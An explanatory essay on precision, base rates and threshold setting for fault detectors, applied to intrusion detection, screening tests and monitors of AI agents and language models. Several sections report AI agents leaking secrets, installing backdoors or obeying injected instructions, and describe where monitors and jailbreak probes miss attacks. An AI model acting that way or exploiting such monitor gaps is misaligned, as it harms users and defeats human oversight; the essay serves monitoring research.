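The three-indicator detector could in theory reach 9,999 if the operator raised the threshold far enough. But it would then catch only about one fault every three years, and even that assumes the bell curves are accurate so far into their tails. To catch half of the faults and have half of its alarms be real, a detector would need a separation of about 3.9, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.997. That would take around 15 independent indicators with *d* = 1.

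*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) presents the inequality as a universal limit. It holds however the detector works, so it applies equally to a regression, a neural network and a human judge. The paper is about tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. The rate of violent re-arrest is 2% to 5% in most places. At 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve about 2 to 6, which at the same base rate would make 6% to 16% of the labels correct.

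Pollanen proves that recalibrating the scores, a common response to such results, cannot improve detection if the new scores keep the old order. Recalibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, cases given a 5% probability of a fault are faulty 5% of the time. But for every threshold on the old scale, some threshold on the new scale flags exactly the same cases, so recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. The operator could label each batch of alarms with an accurate probability of 0.28%, but the batch would contain the same sessions.

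The name "wall" is slightly misleading, because the ratio depends on the alarm's threshold, and a stricter threshold usually raises it. The inequality rules out high precision only at thresholds where the ratio is too low. The underlying relationship is standard in epidemiology, as Pollanen acknowledges.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The same problem affects intrusion detection, the automated search of computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which expanded a conference paper from 1999, worked through an example with these assumptions:

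- A small network with a couple of dozen users produces 1,000,000 log records a day.
- It suffers two break-ins a day, and each one affects 10 records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.
- One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and will stop trusting the system if around half of them are false.

With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect recall, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. If recall fell to 70%, the share would still be 58%. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms rather than their ability to recognise intrusions.

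The assumption about the security officer is the least certain. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

The target of 1 in 100,000 also depends on the unit being judged. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. If the system judged each of 24 users once a day, and the break-ins involved two of their accounts, the base rate would be 1 in 12. With perfect recall, half the alarms would then be real at a false alarm rate of 9%. The officer can tolerate two false alarms a day in both cases, even though 9% sounds far easier to achieve. Axelsson recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects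 to detect, which avoids this confusion.

Few detectors of the time came close to the target. In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, several systems had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. All the anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close, including the best one in a large US government evaluation of detectors that look for known attack patterns. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson doubted that the results would apply to real networks.

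### Recent detectors at realistic base rates

Academic conferences have started to screen papers for references that a language model invented. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries. Without database access, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the good ones. On the main public part of the benchmark, where 54% of the entries were bad, its precision (the share of flagged entries that are bad) was 71%. If only 2% of entries were bad, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, its precision would be 4.0%.

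Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the independent checkers at that base rate, about 16%. It caught only 48% of the bad entries, but it wrongly flagged just 5% of the good ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher recall, catching 91% of the bad entries, but it wrongly flagged 70% of the good ones, so its precision was 2.6%.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to three publication databases raised its recall to 96.7%, but its false alarm rate rose to 47.8% and its precision was only 4.0%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. This OR rule causes false alarms because each database is missing many real papers. They suggest flagging an entry only when all the databases lack it or when its details contradict a record.

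These false alarm rates also depend on how the models' instructions are worded. In a test on 150 entries, changing only the wording moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. An operator who rewrites the instructions should therefore measure the rate again.

A published precision can look much better if it is calculated for a higher fault rate. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents for actions such as stealing data or installing a backdoor. The best monitor, which used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step, caught 95.4% of the rogue sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. Its reported precision of 60% is a projection for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue sessions in the benchmark's larger test set. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 1.7%.

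Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% realistic, and even conservative, because other benchmarks report higher failure rates. However, some of those benchmarks consist of tasks meant to provoke harmful behaviour.

The 5.6% false alarm rate is also uncertain, since it comes from 6 false alarms in 108 clean sessions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so precision at the 8.1% base rate could be anywhere from 42% to 76%. A test of this size cannot confirm the low false alarm rates that rare faults require. Even if a monitor raised no alarms in 108 clean sessions, its true false alarm rate could be nearly 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 clean sessions without a false alarm.

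### How a fused detector lost to one of its parts

In the cases so far, rarity lowers the precision of every detector. It can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found this with an ensemble that detects AI-generated images by combining five scores from three existing detectors, using a stack of small decision trees. On 1,000 real photographs of faces and 1,000 generated ones, the ensemble and its best component were both 94.7% accurate. If only 1% of images were generated, however, the component would have a precision of 56.5% and the ensemble 12.8%.

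The explanation lies in which errors each detector made:

| | Component | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images missed | 99 | 40 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 7 | 66 |
| Total errors | 106 | 106 |
| Precision at a 50% base rate | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| Precision at 1% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| Precision at 0.1% | 11.4% | 1.4% |

The ensemble missed 59 fewer generated images and wrongly flagged 59 more real ones. On a balanced test set, these changes leave accuracy the same. In a stream where 99% of images are real, they raise the false alarm rate from 0.7% to 6.6% and improve recall slightly.

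Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Singh and colleagues used 0.5 for every detector, but a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on different scales. The ensemble had also learned its weights from another, roughly balanced collection of images. On the faces, it ranked images slightly less well than the component did (AUC 0.990 versus 0.996).

Refitting the ensemble on the face images raised its AUC to 0.9985 and reduced its errors to 39. But at a threshold of 0.5 it still wrongly flagged about 20 of the 1,000 real images, so at a base rate of 0.1% its precision would be 4.7%, below the component's 11.4%. A higher threshold might give the refitted ensemble higher precision than the component. An operator who compared the two by AUC or accuracy and kept the default threshold would choose the detector that raises more false alarms.

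The size of the component's advantage is uncertain because the estimate rests on only seven false alarms. At a 1% base rate, its precision is plausibly between about 39% and 73%, still far above the ensemble's 12.8%. But neither figure is likely to hold for other images. The real and generated faces had different compression settings, and the detectors may have responded to that difference. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, Singh and colleagues could not distinguish any of the detectors from random guessing.

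The table applies the same base rate to detectors from the three studies. The tasks differ, so the table shows only how much the likelihood ratio matters.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Ratio | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 on citations | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on citations | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Image ensemble, original weights | 96.0% | 6.6% | 15 | 1.4% |
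| GPT-4.1-mini on coding agents | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 1.7% |
| Best image component | 90.1% | 0.7% | 129 | 11.4% |

### Checking the same session many times

The false alarm rate in the formula must refer to the same unit as the base rate, so an operator who monitors every step needs the rate per session. If the monitor checks a healthy session *n* times, and each check independently gives a false alarm with probability *f*, the share of healthy sessions with at least one false alarm is

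1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Checks per session | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 23 | 69% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 9.5% |

Raghav (2026) measured this effect in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. Two AI agents shared a workspace. One held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share, and the other kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations each time that agent was about to write something. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where the other agent never asked for the secret.

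In test episodes with the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. That may be acceptable to an operator who reviews single calls. But a typical episode in which the agent refused to the end had 23 scored calls. If flags were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per call would produce at least one flag in 69% of such episodes. The probe flagged 59% of them, so stopping the agent at the first flag would have interrupted most of the episodes in which it followed the rule.

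The observed figure is lower because the flags clustered in certain episodes. If they had clustered completely, every flag would have fallen in the same 5% of episodes. At 59%, the 23 calls behaved roughly like 17 independent ones. An operator should therefore measure the false alarm rate on whole sessions, since the formula that assumes independence can overstate it and the rate per check can greatly understate it.

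Raghav also tried a threshold strict enough to flag only about one refusing episode in 20. It caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. When Raghav instead set the strict threshold using the probe's training episodes, it flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes.

Checking often makes a fault easier to find if it leaves signs at many steps, but harder to find if it leaves signs at only one. Suppose the three-indicator detector checks each of 23 steps, and the operator accepts alarms on only 1% of healthy sessions. The false alarm rate per step must then be about 1 in 2,300. If each fault shows at a single step, with the usual separation of 1.73, the detector would catch about 6 of the 100 faults, compared with 28 for a single check at the right step.

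Counting many indicators creates a similar problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks people against 1,000 suspicious attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it would flag about 226 of every million innocent people.

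For an AI service with 100 faults in a million sessions, 226 false alarms a day would be an excellent result. But that figure depends on every healthy session having the same chance of a match. Suppose 5% of healthy sessions are unusually long and match each attribute twice as often. About 8% of these long sessions would then reach 15 matches, raising false alarms to roughly 4,400 a day, nearly all from this group.

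### Healthy cases that resemble faults

Those long sessions are hard negatives, and a small group of them can cause most of a detector's false alarms. Suppose 2% of healthy sessions involve tests that keep failing for harmless reasons, and the detector flags 25% of them but only 0.5% of all other healthy sessions. Its overall false alarm rate is then about 1%, as in the running example, and the small group causes about half of the false alarms. If a new product feature doubled the group's size, false alarms would rise from about 9,900 to 14,800 a day without any change to the detector.

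Hard negatives may have inflated the 5.6% false-alarm rate from Felicia and colleagues, because every clean session used to measure it was matched to a rogue session with the same task. If most of the clean sessions were ordinary, the monitor's precision at an 8.1% base rate could be higher than 60%.

A test can also underestimate the false alarm rate if healthy cases change afterwards. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Many of these were published after the model's training data ended, and it classified papers it had not seen as invented. Its recall also rose, to 95.8%, because it flagged nearly everything. At a 2% base rate, its precision would fall from 4.0% to about 2.5%.

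Uneven monitoring can turn ordinary cases into hard negatives. Pollanen models two groups that commit violent offences at the same rate, but the police watch one group more closely. Innocent people in that group collect more recorded risk factors, such as past arrests, so a tool that counts these factors flags those people more often. In one calculation with assumed values, precision for the closely watched group was one-sixth of that for the other group. The same could happen to an AI service that logs coding sessions in more detail than ordinary chats and then counts the warning signs in each log.

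Some hard negatives are so similar to real faults that no threshold can separate them. Raghav ran new episodes in which the operator's rule allowed the agent to share the secret. When an agent shared the secret just after reading it, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of the disclosures, whether or not the rule allowed them. The probe had mostly learned to recognise when a disclosure was coming rather than whether it would break a rule.

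Such look-alikes limit precision. Suppose 1 in 1,000 healthy sessions in the running example is a look-alike, with scores distributed like those of the faulty sessions. There are then about 1,000 look-alikes and 100 real faults a day. Any threshold flags the same fraction of both groups, so precision could not exceed 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%, even if no other healthy session raised an alarm. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alarms but would not change that limit. To exceed it, the operator needs new information that differs between the two groups, such as whether the user had permission to see the secret.

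## Setting the threshold and confirming alarms in stages

Checking whether a user had permission to see a secret usually takes a person or a slow program, and no operator can check a million sessions a day this way. The threshold determines which sessions are checked. An operator can set it by how many reviews staff have time for, or by comparing what a review costs with what it saves.

### Starting from review capacity

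Suppose reviewers can check 500 sessions a day. Faults are so rare that nearly all 500 will be healthy, so the detector can flag about 0.05% of the 999,900 healthy sessions. If scores follow bell curves, this puts the threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the healthy mean. The three-indicator detector would then catch about 6 of the 100 daily faults, and about one alarm in 85 would be real.

This method needs no estimate of the base rate. The operator can rank the day's sessions and review the top 500. But a ranking has to wait until the day is over, so an operator who wants to interrupt running sessions needs a fixed threshold. The number of alarms will then vary from day to day, especially if one user produces many odd sessions.

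An operator with the capacity to review 500 sessions a day still has to decide whether 500 is the right number. Reviewing 1,000 a day would catch about 9 faults instead of 6, and whether three more faults justify 500 more reviews depends on what a missed fault costs.

### Starting from costs

Suppose a review costs *c*, and reviewing a faulty session averts a loss of *L*. If a session has a probability *p* of being faulty, reviewing it gains *pL* − *c* on average. It is therefore worth reviewing when

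*p* > *c* / *L*

If a review costs $2 and a missed fault costs $10,000, the cutoff is a 0.02% probability of a fault, or 1 in 5,000. A randomly chosen session in the running example has a 0.01% probability, so reviewing it would lose a dollar on average. A session needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to be worth reviewing.

The three-indicator detector reaches that ratio at a score of 1.27. About 68 faulty sessions and 103,000 healthy ones score higher. Reviewing them all would cost about $206,000 a day and avert losses of about $679,000, but it would take 200 times as many reviews as the staff can do. At the capacity threshold, a session that barely raises an alarm has a 0.66% probability of a fault, so one more review there would cost $2 and avert $66 on average. A gap that large is a reason to hire more reviewers or find a cheaper test.

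The cutoff applies to each session, not to the average alarm. If the operator lowered the threshold until only 0.02% of alarms were real, the detector would flag about 476,000 sessions a day and the reviews would cost as much as they saved. The loss in the formula includes only what a review would avert. If reviewers recognise 80% of faults and can undo half of the damage, reviewing a faulty session averts $4,000 on average instead of $10,000, and the cutoff rises to 0.05%.

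In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) formalises both methods as objectives the operator can maximise, either recall under a limit on false alarms or benefits minus costs. Gao used the first because the experiments did not measure the costs of reviews and blocked actions. Many operators also lack cost estimates, especially when the fault is a deception whose harm is hard to quantify.

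### Correcting probabilities to the true base rate

The cost rule works only if the detector's probabilities are correct for live traffic. If the three-indicator detector had been trained on data in which half the sessions were faulty, and the operator applied the 0.02% cutoff to its uncorrected probabilities, it would flag all but about 25 of the day's million sessions. Reviewing the flagged sessions would cost $2 million and prevent at most $1 million in losses.

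The correction works on odds. The operator divides the reported odds by the odds of a fault in the training data, then multiplies by the odds in live traffic. For example, suppose 30% of the training cases were faulty and the detector gives a session a 70% probability of a fault:

1. The reported odds are 7:3, or 2.33.
2. The odds of a fault in the training data were 3:7, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives a likelihood ratio of 5.4.
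3. Multiplying by the live odds of 1:9,999 gives a probability of 0.054%.

The session is still worth reviewing, but a fault is far from probable. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes e-valuator, a monitor that uses the same division. The monitor trains classifiers on labelled examples, then removes the base rate of those examples to estimate a likelihood ratio.

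The operator still has to supply the base rate of faults in live sessions. If only one session in 100,000 were faulty, a session would need a likelihood ratio of 20 to be worth reviewing, and the detector would flag about 4,700 sessions a day instead of 103,000. Reviews correct a bad estimate of the base rate slowly, because 50,000 reviews of sessions that each have a 0.02% probability of being faulty would find about ten faults.

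### How much healthy data a low false alarm rate needs

Whichever method the operator uses, the threshold is useful only if its false alarm rate on new sessions is close to the intended one. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the operator tests *n* independent healthy sessions. The probability of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the test produces no false alarms, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

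3 / *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and credited it to Hanley. They state it for *n* above 30. A limit of 0.01% requires an *n* of 30,000.

A good detector can easily fail that test. If its true rate were 0.005%, half the limit, it would still raise at least one false alarm in 30,000 sessions 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few false alarms:

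| False alarms allowed | Healthy sessions needed to show a rate below 0.05% | Needed for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 47,400 |
| 5 | 21,000 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 34,000 | 170,000 |

The same detector would pass the 170,000-session test 77% of the time. The operator should choose the size of the test beforehand, because repeating a test until the detector passes makes the stated confidence too high.

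A service with a million sessions a day has enough data for this. Staff need to check only the alarms, because a session that raises no alarm cannot be a false alarm. The few faulty sessions in the sample barely affect the total.

Laboratory tests are much smaller, and their sessions are often related. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe monitored an agent operating business software through a browser. The 173 usable test runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but these came from few independent task templates, only 28 of which had healthy runs. Gao had 23 healthy templates for setting the threshold. A limit of 10% requires at least 29 and a limit of 5% requires at least 59, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

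### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns a set of healthy cases into a threshold with a stated guarantee. For false alarms, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* healthy sessions that nobody used to build the detector, and score them.
2. For each possible threshold, count the sessions that score above it. Call this number *k*.
3. Use the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than the chosen limit.

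The guarantee depends on the new healthy session coming from the same source as the old ones. The new session is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1 when all the sessions are ordered by score, and it raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top *k* + 1. The method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve or that the detector works in a particular way. If the detector is poor, the false alarm rate still stays within the limit, but recall is low.

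Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved a more general version in *Conformal Risk Control*, which can limit the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of faults missed meets this condition because lowering the threshold, the more cautious choice, never increases it, but the share of alarms that are false can rise or fall as the threshold changes. If a loss doesn't meet the condition, its average can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

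The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, the cases used to choose the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

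Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* that an operator has only one calibration set. With a limit of 0.01%, the rule needs at least 9,999 healthy sessions, and with exactly that many it sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The false alarm rate then averages 0.01% across such sets, but it would be above 0.01% for 37% of them and above 0.03% for 5%. Reehorst and Schniter therefore choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a stated probability. With 100,000 healthy sessions and a limit of 0.05%, a threshold that meets the limit on average lets 49 sessions score above it, while one that meets the limit with 95% confidence allows 38. In the running example, the stricter threshold would make the detector miss less than one additional fault a day.

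Schirmer and colleagues applied both versions to language models as they generate answers. A second model scores each step of an answer, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step that crosses the threshold. The calibration counts a healthy answer as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, so the false-alarm limit applies to the whole answer, regardless of its length. In tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the limit. The more complicated e-valuator monitors did not consistently catch more faults, and they raised alarms later.

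Recall varied widely at the same limit. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper, the average version with a 20% limit caught about 80% of wrong solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. It caught almost all the harmful answers in one collection, for which the scoring model was specially trained, but only 32% in another, where an e-valuator caught 54%. The limits are also far too loose for rare faults. One experiment used limits from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would mean 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

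If new cases differ from the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer applies. Gao saw this in a test of agents that read tool outputs containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Each case was one task attempted ten times, and the calibration and test sets contained different tasks. Gao used 100 calibration cases and a limit of 10% with 95% confidence. The agent, the probe and the threshold stayed the same for the test set, but 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%) had an alarm on at least one safe attempt. If the two sets had been alike, the probability of a result at least this bad would have been about 0.2%.

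### Confirming alarms with a second test

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves the operator with a poor trade-off. At 500 reviews a day, the three-indicator detector misses 94 faults. A second check can help if it adds new information. For example, if the assistant claims to have run tests, a program could rerun them and compare the results. This would be too slow for every session but not for a few percent of them.

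Suppose this confirming test catches 90% of faulty sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy ones, and that its errors are independent of the detector's. The operator sets the detector to a loose false alarm rate of 5%, so it passes on about 53 faulty sessions and 50,000 healthy ones. The confirming test then leaves about 48 faults and 250 false alarms, a precision of 16%. With its threshold set to raise only 250 false alarms, the detector alone would catch 4 faults.

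The detector's threshold now controls how much work reaches the confirming test:

| Detector's false alarm rate | Sessions that get the confirming test | Faults left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 48 | 250 | 16% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 73 | 1,000 | 6.8% |
| No detector | 1,000,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

A fault that the detector misses never reaches the confirming test, so the detector should use a lower threshold than it would alone. At a false alarm rate of 8.8%, the two tests together would fill the 500 daily reviews and catch about 58 faults. The detector alone catches 6 with the same number of reviews.

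### When the two tests share errors

The figure of 250 false alarms holds only if the confirming test is as accurate on the detector's false alarms as on ordinary healthy sessions. Often it won't be, because the detector has selected the healthy sessions that look most like faults. If the confirming test is a language model reading the same transcripts, the long, confused sessions that misled the detector may mislead it too. The table holds each test's accuracy fixed and varies only how much their errors overlap.

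| Relation between the two tests | Faults left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48 | 250 | 16% |
| Scores correlated 0.5 within each class | 52 | 2,050 | 2.5% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 53 | 5,000 | 1.1% |

The middle row assumes bell curves. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the false alarms by eight, and the operator would no longer have enough reviewers. The number of faults caught rises slightly when both stages tend to miss the same ones, because some of the faults that the confirming test would have missed never reach it. With the greatest possible overlap, the detector removes none of the confirming test's false alarms. It only avoids running that test on every session, and it misses 37 of the 90 faults that the test would have caught alone.

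The operator should therefore measure the confirming test's false alarm rate on healthy sessions that the detector has flagged. The 5% setting produces about 50,000 of these a day, so the data are easy to collect. If the rate is 4% instead of 0.5%, the two tests tend to raise false alarms on the same sessions, and a confirming test that uses different evidence would probably help more than a stricter threshold.

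### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged test that informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, its main language model. The probes are meant to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads activations that Gemini has already computed, so it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

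The cascade has two thresholds. A prompt counts as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model in the Gemini family, classifies the prompts in between.

The upper threshold would be risky for faults as rare as those in the running example, because even very high scores come mostly from healthy sessions. It makes sense to confirm every alarm unless the detector is much stronger.

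Kramár and colleagues set the single-probe thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much the team wanted to avoid blocking ordinary users. The table gives the error rates of the single classifiers on test data.

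| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.18% |

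The first two columns of errors cover only short prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts reworded to get past a model's safeguards. The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of words of code barely changes the average. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens (pieces of words) and uses the highest average.

Flash alone has a lower weighted error than the selected probe, but this ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues originally set that weight to 1 and raised it to 5 because too many attacks were getting through. With the original weight, the probe's error is 0.88% and Flash's is 1.32%.

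The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, which is plausible because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

Kramár and colleagues say that the best cascade passes about 8% of cases to Flash, but in an appendix they give about 3% for the same setting. They also say that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. That fits 3% better than 8%, unless the cases passed on are unusually short or the cost refers to another setting. In the running example, 3% would mean 30,000 calls to Flash a day, and 8% would mean 80,000.

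The error bars are 95% confidence intervals, and most overlap, so they are too wide to show that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. For the probes, they show how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and again kept the one that did best on validation data. For Flash, they show only the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. The cascade's bars combine both kinds of uncertainty.

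Some of the error rates are also based on very few cases. On long ordinary prompts, the selected probe raised 10 false alarms in 812 and Flash raised 6, so the true rates could be from 0.7% to 2.3% for the probe and from 0.3% to 1.6% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that they swept the cascade's thresholds on the test data, which may make it look slightly better than it is. The saving in compute is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because it comes from sending most prompts to a probe that takes almost no compute to run.

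## Estimating the faults that the detector misses

An operator can measure precision by reviewing alarms, but recall also depends on the faults that raised no alarm. The running example assumes 100 faults a day, but in live traffic nobody knows the total. Reviewing only the alarms makes recall look far better than it is.

### Verification bias

Suppose the three-indicator detector runs at a 1% false alarm rate, and reviewers check every alarm from one day and confirm 28 faults. Two users also complain about sessions that raised no alarm, and reviewers confirm a fault in each. Of the 30 known faults, 28 raised an alarm, so recall appears to be 93%. But there were 100 faults that day, and the other 70 are missing from the data, so the true recall is 28%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises whenever a test's result influences which cases get checked.

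Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a medical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the rates found among checked cases to the unchecked ones. Write *n*<sub>a</sub> for the number of cases with an alarm and *p*<sub>a</sub> for the share of checked alarms that are real, and write *n*<sub>s</sub> and *p*<sub>s</sub> for the same quantities among silent cases, the ones without an alarm. Then

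recall = *n*<sub>a</sub>*p*<sub>a</sub> / (*n*<sub>a</sub>*p*<sub>a</sub> + *n*<sub>s</sub>*p*<sub>s</sub>)

In the example, applying the rate of 50/75 to the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and applying 5/40 to the 400 normal scans gives 50. The corrected recall is 67/(67 + 50), or 57%.

The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the checked ones are typical of the rest. Sessions that users complain about are not typical. If the operator entered the two complaints as the only checked silent sessions, all the checked silent sessions would be faulty, and the formula would give an estimate of 990,000 faulty sessions, which is every silent session. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests, for studies in which the results of several tests determine who gets checked.

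Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two cases. If doctors had found 2 cancers among the 40 normal scans instead of 5, the corrected recall would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case among the women examined would have reduced it to 70%. If the original data had no missed cases, resampling to get a confidence interval does not help, because no resample can contain one either.

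### Auditing silent sessions at random

The operator can satisfy the assumption by choosing the silent sessions at random. This gives an unbiased estimate of the number of missed faults, but it is slow. If 1 session in 10,000 has a fault, reviewers will find about one fault in 10,000 sessions, and slightly fewer if they skip sessions that raised an alarm.

Suppose reviewers check 20,000 random silent sessions, which would take 40 days at 500 a day. They would find 1.5 faults on average, and each one would add about 50 missed faults a day to the estimate. Finding one would give an estimated recall of 36%, and finding two would give 22%. They would have a 23% chance of finding none, which would give an estimated recall of 100%.

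Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this problem in searches for legal documents. In one scenario, a search had found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall was 25%. With random samples of 100 documents from the results and 100 from the rest, the estimated recall averaged 31%. The estimate of missed documents was unbiased, but it is part of the denominator of recall, so samples with few or no missed documents pull the average up. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to take a small sample, since it is less likely to include a missed document.

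### Reviewing more sessions near the threshold

A score-stratified audit divides the silent sessions into bands by score and samples some bands more heavily than others. The table divides the running example's sessions at false alarm rates of 1% and 10%. The last two columns assume that reviewers check every alarm and 10,000 sessions from each silent band.

| Band | Sessions | Faults | Sessions per fault | Faults found on average | Faults each one stands for |
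|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10,000 | 27.6 | 363 | 27.6 | 1 |
| Between 1% and 10% | 90,000 | 39.8 | 2,300 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Below 10% | 900,000 | 32.6 | 28,000 | 0.4 | 90 |

To estimate the faults in a band, the operator multiplies the number found by the number of sessions in the band and divides by the number reviewed. Suppose reviewers check every alarm, one in 9 sessions in the middle band and one in 90 in the low band, and find 28, 4 and 0 faults respectively. The estimated number of missed faults is 4 × 9 = 36, and the estimated recall is 28/64, or 44%. A single fault found in the low band would have added 90 missed faults and reduced the estimated recall to 18%.

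The low band contains fewer than half of the missed faults but contributes 89% of the variance in their estimated number. In the most efficient audit, most reviews therefore go to that band. The table compares ways to allocate 20,000 reviews across silent sessions. The true number of missed faults is 72.

| Audit | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random | 60 |
| 10,000 reviews in each band | 57 |
| 5,200 in the middle band, 14,800 in the low band | 52 |
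| Best possible sampling rate at every score | 45 |

In the third audit, a session in the middle band is still 3.5 times as likely to be reviewed as one in the low band. The last row requires the operator to know the probability of a fault at each score, and it is equivalent to cutting the number of reviews in a random audit by 43%.

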